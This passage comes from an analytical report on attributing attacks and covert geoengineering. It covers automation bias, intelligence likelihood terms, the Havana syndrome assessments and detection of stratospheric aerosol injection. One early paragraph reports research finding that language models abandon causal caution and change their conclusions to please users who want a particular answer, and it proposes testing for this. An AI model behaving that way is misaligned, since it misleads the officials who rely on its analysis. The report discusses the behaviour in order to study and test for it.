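Suppose the system's answers have been right only 60% of the time when it assigned them a probability of 80%, and there is a 70% chance that B ordered the attack if A carried it out. The chance that A did it on B's orders is then 42% (0.6 × 0.7). The agency could have worked this out, but it had no reason to ask about the system's calibration because the note didn't mention a system. If a partner country's agency then cites the assessment, the minister can add that two services agree, although both rely on the same finding.

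Language models may also do some of the rewriting. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they stop being cautious about causal claims in some contexts, and readers' trust in fluent explanations may make the damage worse. Models may also change their conclusions to suit a user who wants a particular answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) proposes testing for this by using invented data with a known answer and checking whether a model that reaches the right conclusion keeps it under pressure. An agency could test an attribution system the same way, by giving it a scenario in which B is innocent and repeatedly asking for a stronger case against B.

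### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. An analyst might copy a wrong name from the system into a note, or ignore a suspicious log because the system didn't flag it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people take a machine's advice on a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch. Some people read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while others read that it was still being tested.

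People switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity seems to make people easier to sway. Confidence in their own ability also mattered, since people who had got every practice question right switched about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because much of the advice was correct, so these figures measure people's willingness to follow a machine's advice, right or wrong.

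Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured responses to good and bad AI advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier images, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

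The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they also started out better at the task, with 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the other group. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI the more common mistake. I wouldn't take that figure at face value, because it seems to include trials in which people agreed with the advice.

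The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, about four-ninths of them with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,560 trials with advice, close to the study's total of 1,592, so the total appears to include trials in which people kept an answer that the AI had agreed with.

Attribution systems usually give reasons, and reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning had less than half the unassisted raters' odds of being right. Seeing only the judgement had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But in *From Text to Trust* (2025), where people predicted strangers' incomes or reoffending with an AI model's help, adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change how often they followed the first model's mistakes.

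Officials may also leave an AI's mistaken attribution uncorrected because checking it can take weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

None of these experiments had professional analysts attribute an attack. Analysts know more than the participants did and have more than ten seconds to decide, but they seldom find out when they are wrong, so they have fewer chances to learn when to distrust a system.

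### Words for likelihood

ODNI's analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), give US analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly encourage them not to mix the two.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
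| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Adjacent bands share an endpoint, so the agency in the invented case could have described 80% as either "likely" or "very likely". It followed the rules by choosing "very likely", but a reader who looks the term up will find a range that goes up to 95%.

ICD 203 sets a scale for likelihood but doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. Confidence may rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts have to explain where their uncertainty comes from, which earlier estimates often failed to do. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the Iraq war, among those with unexplained confidence language. Saylor Academy's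 *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses an estimate that expressed "high confidence" that Iran would be unable to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The estimate gave no likelihood, so the prediction reads as a certainty.

Readers often disagree about what words for likelihood mean. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the CIA office that wrote it, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

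Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people online in 2019. When people saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Neither a link to the table of ranges nor a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word helped much. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match to 66%. David Budescu and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2014 with the terms that the UN's climate panel uses. Across 24 countries, people who saw only the words tended to read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

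Many analysts dislike numbers because they look more precise than the evidence allows. Kent's attempt to standardise the words failed partly for this reason. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief calls the ICD 203 scale restrictive and estimates that only a "tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used it. In the same article, the analyst uses "quite unlikely" for anything below 30%, which covers all or part of three ICD 203 bands. The format that worked best in Wintle's experiment gives a range in brackets, which takes up little space and avoids false precision, so the objection to numbers is weak against it.

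### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, US officials in Havana began reporting severe headaches, dizziness and other symptoms, often after hearing a strange sound. Colleagues in other countries later reported similar episodes, which the government calls anomalous health incidents. One suspected cause was a weapon that emits pulses of radio energy. Seven intelligence agencies considered whether a foreign adversary was responsible, in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) and again in its *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025).

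| Agencies | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Very unlikely; moderate-to-high confidence | Unchanged |
| Three | Very unlikely; moderate confidence | Unchanged |
| One | Unlikely; low confidence | Roughly even chance that a foreign actor used a new weapon or prototype on a small number of people; low confidence |
| One | Unlikely; low confidence | Roughly even chance that a foreign actor has developed such a weapon, but unlikely that it used one in these incidents; low confidence |

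On the ICD 203 scale, "very unlikely" means a 5–20% chance. The five agencies used that term rather than the lower one available, "almost no chance". An official who took it to mean the matter was closed would have overlooked a chance of up to one in five.

The split in 2023 was partly about how much weight to give a failed search. The majority pointed out that in some key cases investigators had comprehensive information about the location and still found no sign of an adversary. One dissenting agency found this less compelling because US intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities before. By January 2025, new reports suggesting progress in foreign research on directed-energy weapons had led the two dissenters to change their judgements. The other five agencies kept theirs. Progress in research makes an attack more feasible, but it is only indirect evidence that one took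 place.

Public summaries kept only some of this detail. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases IC assessment on AHIs*, the director of national intelligence attributed the 2023 conclusion to "most" agencies. VOA (2025) began its story on the second assessment by describing the agencies together as unconvinced that an adversary was involved, but then explained that five of the seven endorsed the main conclusion. KEYT reported both dissents and their low confidence.

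Seventeen months later, press reports blurred the differences further. In *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*, Lillis wrote that a foreign campaign was "unlikely" according to the 2023 assessment and that foreign responsibility was "very unlikely" according to the 2025 one. 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026) did the same. Between the two assessments, five agencies had kept their judgement and two had become more open to the possibility of foreign involvement. Both articles mention disagreement among officials, but a reader comparing the two phrases would think the agencies had become surer that no foreign state was involved.

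#### Withdrawing the assessments

On June 11, 2026, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. In a memo, the office alleged that analysts had left out evidence against their conclusions, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. It also accused them of limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that rested on a lack of evidence.

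Republicans in Congress had pressed for this. Crawford (2024), in *Investigating the Intelligence Community’s Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents*, had alleged that the 2023 assessment lacked analytic integrity. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee replied that the Republicans had found no new evidence of an adversary's involvement or of improper analysis, according to The Hill's *Intel Republicans find adversaries likely behind AHI attacks, triggering blowback*.

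A second committee report followed in December 2026, after 74 interviews. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) accuses CIA analysts of overstating the reliability of medical evidence and failing to disclose the agency's role in producing it. Scribner (2026), in *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour*, adds that some of the medical evaluations took place more than 1,400 days after the symptoms. If these allegations are right, the assessments deserved less confidence than the majority gave them, because a scan nearly four years later could easily miss a healed injury. But the report doesn't establish a cause or a culprit, and the committee's senior Democrat disputes some of its findings.

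Withdrawing a judgement that an attack was very unlikely doesn't make an attack likely. If analysts did exclude evidence of foreign involvement, the probability should rise, but outsiders can't tell by how much while that evidence remains secret. Officials can also prejudge the answer in favour of an attack. In July 2026 the Pentagon put the disputed cause in its investigating team's name, renaming it the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team (*Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth*, 2026).

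Political appointees can use analytic standards to correct bad work or to remove unwelcome conclusions. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 earlier intelligence products, citing poor method and political bias. Stabile, in *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, examined one of them, judged its analysis strong and blamed its withdrawal on the administration's politics. An agency that withdraws an assessment could answer the suspicion of political motives by stating what the analysts left out and how likely it now considers their conclusion.

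### Safeguards and how well they work

The best-known safeguard is analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts list every plausible explanation, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the outage, they would include an accident and an unknown attacker, so the method could at least add these two possibilities to the system's list of eight groups.

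Trials have found that analysis of competing hypotheses does little to improve accuracy. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported in 2018 that intelligence analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate on a probability task than colleagues who hadn't. In a study that Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel published in 2019, trained analysts skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. One likely weakness is that the label "consistent" doesn't show how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. For example, Group A's unusual way of scrambling code is consistent with an attack by A or by someone else, but it favours A by 16 to 1 if nobody is imitating A.

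In the 2018 trial, the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. Agencies could easily reduce error in the same way, provided that the analysts don't all start from the same model's answer.

#### Second teams

For the January 2025 assessment of Havana syndrome, the National Intelligence Council asked analysts who had never worked on the subject how its conclusion could be wrong. They suggested four possibilities: a covert operation had escaped detection, an adversary had made a scientific breakthrough, important symptoms were hidden among common ones, or natural illnesses had come first and given an adversary the idea of building a device to harass people. The published summary gives no probability for any of these, so readers can't tell whether the exercise changed anyone's mind.

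The case for second teams rests mostly on examples like this, and those examples are mixed. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, officials' estimates that he was in the compound ranged from about 40% to 95%. A team of sceptical outsiders was towards the bottom of that range. He was there, and although one outcome can't show whose estimate was better, a second team can doubt too much. A second team also needs its own access to the raw evidence. If it receives only the analyst's note about group A, it won't know that the list had eight names.

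#### Sources for machine-written claims

ODNI's directive ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. These rules apply to any analytic product, but none specifically covers text written by a language model. A White House framework of October 2024 barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. An analyst who rewrote one paragraph of a machine's draft could argue that the analysis was no longer based "solely" on AI output and so needed no warning.

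A claim can cite its source and still be wrong. *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), an apparently AI-written fact-check from a private project, examined a description of ICD 203 and stated with "High" confidence that "remote" is not one of the directive's terms. In fact, "remote" is in the directive's second set of terms. The check cites an official web page about objectivity as its main source, so a reader can see that it may not have consulted the directive itself, which the "High" rating alone wouldn't show.

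Sources help most when they are easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased people's over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to the exact log entry is therefore more useful than a paragraph of reasoning or a list of 40 reports.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's, as the same research suggests, may help but isn't enough. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched to wrong advice. Prompts that tell users to think harder have a weaker record. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several, and most differences in over-reliance were not statistically significant. People prompted about the AI's assumptions judged its answers less accurately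 than any other group, including those who received no prompt.

#### Scoring past judgements

Scoring past forecasts shows whether the events an agency calls "very likely" happen 80–95% of the time. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate. Where the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious. An agency that knows how accurate its analysts are can also notice when a new AI system makes their judgements more confident without making them more accurate.

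Attributions are much harder to score than forecasts. Havana syndrome, for example, still has no agreed cause after ten years. But investigators can record predictions that later evidence will settle, such as whether a seized server will contain the hidden program or whether group A's tools will turn up at a second utility. If an agency also keeps the system's original output and every later draft, it can score each stage separately and find the stage that introduced the extra confidence.

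## Detecting secret geoengineering and linking weather to it

Nobody has ever confirmed a case of secret geoengineering, so nobody can measure how accurate past attributions of it have been. Governments still want to be able to recognise a case, and at least one senior official has publicly blamed a foreign enemy for a drought.

The method that worries governments most is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which means spreading reflective particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth. Most proposals use sulfur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid over several weeks. The droplets reflect a little sunlight back into space, as they do after a large volcanic eruption. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the Earth's surface cooled by at least half a degree Celsius for about 18 months. The droplets gradually fall out of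 the air, so lasting cooling requires constant injection.

So far, people have tried geoengineering only on a tiny scale. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, identifies at least two privately funded start-ups. One has sent sulfur dioxide up by balloon since 2022, and the other reported in 2025 that it had received $75 million to develop an aircraft-based system.

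A country that suspects stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) after a drought ruins its harvest has to find out whether anyone is injecting material, who is doing it, and whether it caused the drought. Each question needs its own evidence. A satellite can detect particles without showing who released them, and proof that another country released them wouldn't show that they caused the drought.

### Why a large programme is hard to hide

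Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, argue that nobody could secretly change another country's climate with stratospheric aerosols. Satellites that already monitor sulfur pollution from individual sources could detect the fresh plumes of gas, and observers could spot the aircraft. Neither method requires an intelligence service. A small experiment could stay secret, but it would have a negligible effect at the surface. Other countries would have plenty of opportunity to notice a programme before it grew large enough to affect them.

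Whether a country could hide geoengineering depends on how much material it has to release. *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments* (Lange, Niemeier et al., 2025) cites estimates that cooling the Earth by 1°C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Suppose country B releases only a quarter of the lower figure, or 2 million tonnes a year. If each aircraft carries 25 tonnes, B needs 80,000 flights a year, or about 220 a day. Half the weight of sulfur dioxide is oxygen, so B could halve the number of flights by carrying sulfur and burning it in the air, but 110 flights a day would still be hard to miss.

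Near the equator the stratosphere begins at about 18 kilometres, well above where airliners fly, so B would also need unusual aircraft. At high latitudes it begins at about 8 kilometres, which ordinary jets can reach. A programme there would be easier to disguise as normal air traffic, but the particles would fall out sooner, so B would need more of them.

### What satellites can detect

Lange and colleagues tested whether a satellite instrument could detect the droplets themselves. They simulated an instrument like SAGE III, which sits on the International Space Station and measures how much the atmosphere dims the Sun at about 15 sunrises and 15 sunsets a day. Their climate model simulated continuous injections of sulfur dioxide about 19 kilometres above the equator, containing 1 or 2 million tonnes of sulfur a year (2 or 4 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide). The researchers then worked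 out what the instrument would record, including its likely errors.

The injection counted as detectable if the dimming was more than two standard deviations outside its natural range. Once the aerosol layer had built up, which took two years, the dimming easily exceeded that threshold at both injection rates. But after one month at the lower rate, when B would have released roughly 170,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide, the dimming was still within its natural range. The study didn't establish when between one month and two years the programme would become detectable.

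A two-year delay doesn't necessarily undermine the case that B would be caught early. Lange and colleagues describe even these rates as too low to have a significant climatic effect. They also looked for accumulated droplets, whereas Smith and colleagues propose looking for fresh gas. A fresh plume is concentrated in one place, so it should stand out sooner than a thin layer of droplets spread around the world.

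*The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* (Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing satellites cannot detect small, illegal injections of a few tonnes to some tens of tonnes, which one or two aircraft could carry. In simulations, a satellite instrument the researchers propose detected such releases within hours to a few days. The researchers have an interest in showing that a new instrument is needed, but their conclusion is compatible with the claim that large programmes are visible, since B's 2 million tonnes a year would be nearly 5,500 tonnes a day.

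### The American warning system

The United States has been building a system to detect smaller releases of aerosol. It relies on balloons because American satellites can detect only large quantities (Flavelle, 2024, *The New York Times*). Each balloon carries an instrument the size of a lunchbox to about 27 kilometres, where it draws in air and uses a laser to count and measure the particles.

If a balloon found something suspicious, scientists at NOAA, the US agency for weather and ocean research, could put a much more sensitive instrument on a high-flying NASA aircraft. They estimated that this would take up to three weeks and cost $1–1.5 million in flight time. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, has written a program that works backwards from an aerosol plume to estimate its size and where and when it began. In late 2024, the United States was still years away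 from being ready to detect a geoengineering effort.

The balloon network has grown since then, and by August 2026 it had eight sites with regular launches, from Alaska to the South Pole (Smith, Baron and colleagues, 2026, *Global and systematic stratospheric aerosol number and size distributions*). Two are in the tropics, in Suriname and Palau, where regular launches began only in 2025. NOAA had said it would need three to five years of launches to recognise unusual increases with confidence, so those sites may not have a usable baseline until about 2028 to 2030.

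Scientists launch a balloon from Boulder, Colorado, every two or three weeks, but the other sites aim for only one every three months. If the plume from a single release stayed recognisable for six weeks, a site that launched every 13 weeks would have less than an even chance of sending up a balloon in time, and the plume might not be overhead when it did. A programme that ran for years would span many launches, so the network is better suited to detecting a sustained effort than a test flight.

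Uncertain funding also weakens detection. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump Administration Threatens NOAA—Again—as Extreme Weather Looms*, a grant that pays scientists who run NOAA's aerosol networks lapsed on March 24 and resumed about a month later. The group campaigns against the administration's science policy, but the lapse is a matter of record. Eos reports that a proposed federal budget would cut NASA's funding by 23%, including a $1.1 billion cut to the space station that carries SAGE III. Congress may reject those cuts, but if it doesn't, a failure to detect geoengineering will be weaker evidence that none took place.

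### What could hide a programme or imitate one

Volcanic eruptions and large wildfires also put particles into the stratosphere. Lange and colleagues estimated the range of natural variation from 2002 to 2004 data, when the stratosphere was unusually quiet, with only three years of data for each month. In those conditions, the dimming from 1 million tonnes of sulfur a year was roughly ten times the detection threshold. After a big eruption, natural variation could be large enough to hide this dimming. Smith, Baron and colleagues note that such disturbances are so frequent that even identifying quiet periods is difficult.

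However, an eruption would not conceal B's programme for long. Volcanic aerosol fades over a year or two, while B would keep adding its own, and an eruption would not hide 220 flights a day. An investigator may be more likely to mistake natural particles for B's. A large eruption is easy to recognise because satellites can trace its plume to a volcano, but several moderate ones can gradually thicken the aerosol layer without anyone noticing a clear cause.

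In 2009, researchers reported that the stratospheric aerosol layer had been thickening since 2002, and linked the increase to sulfur pollution lifted by the Asian monsoon. Other researchers later argued that moderate volcanic eruptions were the likely cause. This was an ordinary scientific disagreement, but if governments had been worried about secret geoengineering at the time, an unexplained increase that seemed to come from Asia could have started a diplomatic dispute.

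Detection also depends on the material used. A satellite that measures sulfur dioxide wouldn't detect solid particles such as powdered chalk, although instruments that measure dimming might, and the aircraft would be just as visible. Reflective, a non-profit that supports research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), says work is still needed to find the features that distinguish SAI from natural variability.

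The evidence supports Smith and colleagues' central claim when the programme is large, uses sulfur and runs for years. The claim is less secure for solid particles, flights at high latitudes, and the first months after a major eruption. It also depends on several countries continuing to watch and publishing what they find.

### Who is doing it

The aircraft are probably the best evidence of who is responsible. A fleet that makes 220 flights a day needs runways, crews, fuel and a supply of sulfur, and each of these can lead investigators to an operator. The cost also narrows the list of suspects. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. But country B could fly from a base in country A, or hire a company, so investigators might still have to work out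 who gave the orders.

Sandia's program offers another approach, but its developers built and tested it using data from the Pinatubo eruption, a huge release from a single known place. Its success with Pinatubo is weak evidence that it could trace thousands of small releases from moving aircraft.

Researchers have also trained AI systems to recognise SAI from its effects on temperature, rainfall and sea ice. The training data come from climate models because there is no real SAI programme to learn from. A model can simulate the same decades several times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run produces different weather. The system has to learn to distinguish the effects of SAI from these chance differences.

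| Study | What the system had to decide | Possible answers | When it could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labe and colleagues | Whether SAI was under way | Yes or no | Within a decade in most regions, from temperature |
| Dong and colleagues | Where someone was injecting | Seven latitudes | Within two years |
| Petchetti and Visioni | Which strategy someone was using | Five strategies | After 8 to 14 years |

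#### Detecting a programme from temperatures

Labe, Barnes and Hurrell (2023), in *Identifying the regional emergence of climate patterns in the ARISE-SAI-1.5 simulations*, trained a system to identify whether a map of one year's temperatures or rainfall came from a simulated world with stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). One set of simulations used SAI to hold warming at 1.5°C from 2035, and in the other, warming continued. With temperature maps, the system could detect the difference in less than a decade in most regions. Detection was harder with rainfall maps because rainfall varies widely from year to year.

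Using temperatures over land worldwide, the system was right in 92.6% of cases from 2035 to 2069 and made no mistakes after about the first five years. This implies that it was right only about half the time in those first five years, no better than chance. Its task was also easier than a real investigator's, because it only had to distinguish two known futures. An investigator would not know exactly how warm the world would have been without SAI, and a volcanic eruption could cause cooling that matches neither future.

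#### Finding the latitude

*Distinguishing between the Short-Term Climate Responses to Different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Latitudes* (Dong, Barnes and Connolly, 2025) simulated a single actor injecting aerosols at one of seven latitudes. Neural networks could identify the latitude within two years, usually more accurately from temperature than from rainfall. The result depended strongly on how much the actor injected, so an actor who injected less would be harder to locate.

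The researchers could get an answer this quickly partly because the injections were uncoordinated. Injecting at only one latitude, without adjusting the amount to balance the effects, tends to cool some parts of the world much more than others. But the latitude would not by itself identify the country responsible, because the line at 15° north passes through Senegal, India and the Philippines, and an aircraft can release its load over the open ocean.

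#### Identifying the strategy

For a harder task, *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) uses five simulated programmes with the same target, a global temperature 1°C above pre-industrial levels. Each programme adjusted its injections every year to reach it. One injected at the equator, three injected at matching latitudes north and south (15°, 30° or 60°), and one used several latitudes to balance temperatures between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. All five began in 2035 and took ten years to reach the target.

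The researchers had three runs of each strategy, all from the same climate model. They trained a simple classifier on two runs and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each run was the test run once. This gave 15 answers for each simulated year. The classifier used averages for the whole world and for regions such as the Amazon basin and the Southeast Asian monsoon area.

In its best year, the best version of the classifier was right in 13 of 15 cases (87%), compared with the 3 of 15 (20%) expected from guessing. This result comes from a small number of tests and reflects peak rather than typical performance.

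Petchetti and Visioni shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times and repeated the test to find out when the classifier did better than chance. They counted the strategies as distinguishable once accuracy stayed above a threshold from the shuffled tests for two years in a row. With both global and regional averages, this happened in 2043, eight years after the start. It took ten years with regional averages alone and 14 with global averages alone. Changing one setting of the classifier could shift the date by about six years.

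Global temperature alone was almost useless for telling the five programmes apart, because they all aim for the same temperature. No single region was enough either. The equatorial programme and the one at 60° were the easiest to recognise because their effects differ most from the others'.

The classifier has no output for "no deployment". All its training simulations included SAI, because the researchers wanted to know which strategy was in use, not whether one was. Given the world's actual temperatures and rainfall for 2026, it would still output one of the five strategies, which is another case of the closed-list error. An official who saw only that output, with a high probability beside it, might think the system had detected a secret programme.

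The researchers also tested the trained classifier on simulations of the multi-latitude strategy with a target of 1.5°C, which needs less aerosol. It gave the right answer a probability of at most 25–41%, depending on the data used, and often chose a different strategy. A secret programme would probably also be small, so the classifier could misidentify it in the same way.

All these systems learned from simulations, and Petchetti and Visioni warn that their dates may not hold in other models or in the real climate. Even if the dates did hold, counting aircraft would be much faster than waiting 8 to 14 years. The classifiers would be more useful for checking whether a country that openly uses SAI is following its announced strategy.

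### Did it cause this drought?

Suppose everyone agrees that B is injecting sulfur, and then the monsoon fails in country C. Scientists would investigate the link with event attribution, which compares simulations with and without a given cause to estimate how much it changed the probability or severity of a weather event. If a drought this severe occurs in 4% of simulated years without SAI and 6% with it, SAI made such droughts 1.5 times as likely. About a third of the droughts under SAI are then extra ones, but no method can show whether C's drought is one of them.

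SRM360's *Will Scientists Know if SRM Caused Extreme Weather?*, an article on a website about methods of reflecting sunlight, explains why heatwaves are easier to attribute than droughts. Heat is directly tied to the average temperature, which can change by a large amount compared with its normal variation between years. Rainfall varies much more, and its relationship to temperature is more complicated.

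Suppose a region's summer temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1°C, and a heatwave is a summer at least 2°C above the old average. Without stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), this happens in 2.3% of years. If SAI cools the region by 0.4°C in one climate model and 0.6°C in another, the chance falls to 0.8% or 0.5%, respectively. Both models clearly show that SAI made the heatwave less likely, though they differ on how much.

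Suppose rainfall has a standard deviation of 20% of its average, and a drought is a season at least 30% below that average. Without SAI, this happens in 6.7% of years. If SAI reduces average rainfall by 5% in one model, the chance of drought rises to 10.6%. If it increases the average by 5% in another, the chance falls to 4.0%. Country C could cite the first model to demand compensation, and B could cite the second to claim that it had helped.

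In some regions, real climate models disagree even on whether SAI would increase or reduce rainfall, as Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles on the politics of geoengineering. Some of this uncertainty comes from flaws in the models, which research could reduce, but the rest comes from chaotic variation in the climate itself and will remain.

The result also depends on what "without SAI" means. Suppose the chance of a severe drought was 5% before the programme began and is 8% in 2050 with SAI, but warming alone would have raised it to 12% by then. Farmers in country C will see that droughts have become more common since B started. B will reply that they would have been even more common if it had done nothing. Both are right, and event attribution can't settle which comparison should decide who pays.

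To simulate the world with SAI, scientists also need to know how much material B injected, where and for how long, which is hard to establish when the programme is secret. Until they have good estimates, they cannot say much about the drought. An accuser who infers the injection from the drought makes a mistake, because droughts also happen without SAI.

### Accusations without a programme

People can accuse a state of manipulating the weather without evidence of a programme. In July 2018, during a long drought, Brigadier General Gholam Reza Jalali, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation, told reporters that Israel and another country in the region were working together to stop clouds over Iran from releasing rain. He also accused them of stealing clouds and snow. As evidence, he cited a survey that found snow on high mountains from Afghanistan to the Mediterranean, except in Iran.

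The lack of snow was real but poorly explained, like the spots in the yellow rain affair. Ahad Vazife, a senior official at Iran's own weather service, said that the general might have documents he hadn't seen, but that meteorologically no country could steal clouds or snow. He pointed out that Iran had been in drought for years and that other countries had the same problem. He also worried that such accusations would distract people from finding solutions.

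Jalali alleged something closer to cloud seeding than to SAI. GAO (2026) treats both as weather modification but distinguishes short-term, local methods such as cloud seeding from larger efforts to lower global temperatures. In cloud seeding, aircraft or ground equipment release particles, often of silver iodide, into clouds already close to producing rain or snow. Estimates of the extra precipitation range from nothing to about 20%, so seeding can't explain a drought across a country the size of Iran. But it needs only a few small aircraft and leaves no lasting trace in the stratosphere, so a system that detects SAI couldn't have tested his claim.

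Fires on the Hawaiian island of Maui in August 2023 killed about 100 people and destroyed most of the town of Lahaina. Social media users soon made a different kind of accusation, that someone had started the fires with an energy weapon. One widely shared picture of a beam of light in fact showed a SpaceX rocket launch in California in 2018.

Microsoft reported that a network of accounts it linked to the Chinese state had joined in, with posts in at least 31 languages. The posts alleged that the US government had set the fires to test a "weather weapon", and some included AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses. Like the fake video of the strike on Evin Prison, these were fake images of a real event. They were also irrelevant to the claim, since a burning house looks much the same whatever started the fire.

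In October 2024, after more than a year's work, the Maui fire department and federal investigators concluded that the fire in Lahaina was an accident. They found that broken power lines had ignited dry vegetation in the morning, and that high winds revived the fire after firefighters thought they had put it out. These findings explain the fire without a weapon, but they were published 14 months after the accusation.

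In both cases, the accusers built on a real disaster without any sign that someone had modified the weather.

### How blame could lead to conflict

*Sky Wars* (Futerman and Rautenbach, 2025) argues that geoengineering could make climate disasters a cause of conflict. It uses the idea of securitisation, in which leaders present a problem as a threat to national security and so justify measures that people would normally reject, including force.

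When a drought ruins a country's harvest today, its leaders can blame climate change, but billions of people contributed to that. If country B is using SAI, they can blame B instead. The public can then see the drought as harm done by an enemy, and attacking B's aircraft may start to look like self-defence. This can happen even if SAI made the drought less likely, because the argument depends on whether people believe the accusation. In the rainfall example, C's leaders could even cite a respectable climate model to support it.

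Futerman and Rautenbach add a risk from counter-geoengineering, in which country C tries to cancel B's cooling, for instance by releasing gases that warm the planet. B might then blame C for its next heatwave, so each country could blame the other for its bad weather. Other writers have seen counter-geoengineering as a way to avoid war, since C could undo B's cooling without attacking anyone.

The situation this theory describes has never occurred, so there is little evidence for or against it. The mechanism is plausible because governments have made accusations without any programme to point to. But an accusation can remain rhetoric. Iran's charge against Israel led to no military action over the weather, even though the two countries were already enemies.

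In a partial reply, Smith and colleagues say they want to put to rest the fear that another country could secretly manipulate the climate. If detection works as well as they claim, failing to find a programme is strong evidence that there isn't one. Suppose C's government thinks there is a 10% chance that B is running a programme large enough to affect C, and that monitoring would detect 95% of such programmes. If nothing turns up, the probability falls to about 0.6%.

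That reassures only a government that trusts the monitoring. If C thinks the satellites' owners are hiding something, or that the satellites would detect only half of such programmes, the probability falls only to about 5%. C's leaders may also not want reassurance if blaming B is easier than explaining the empty reservoirs. Smith and colleagues address only secret programmes, but much of the danger that Futerman and Rautenbach describe would come from disputes over how B's publicly known programme had affected the weather.

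Detectability therefore removes one reason for suspicion but doesn't end the dispute. Detection would help most if countries that distrust each other ran their own instruments and shared the raw data, so that C didn't have to take anyone's word for the result. This would still do little to settle accusations of cloud seeding, which the same instruments can't detect.

### Particles that identify their maker

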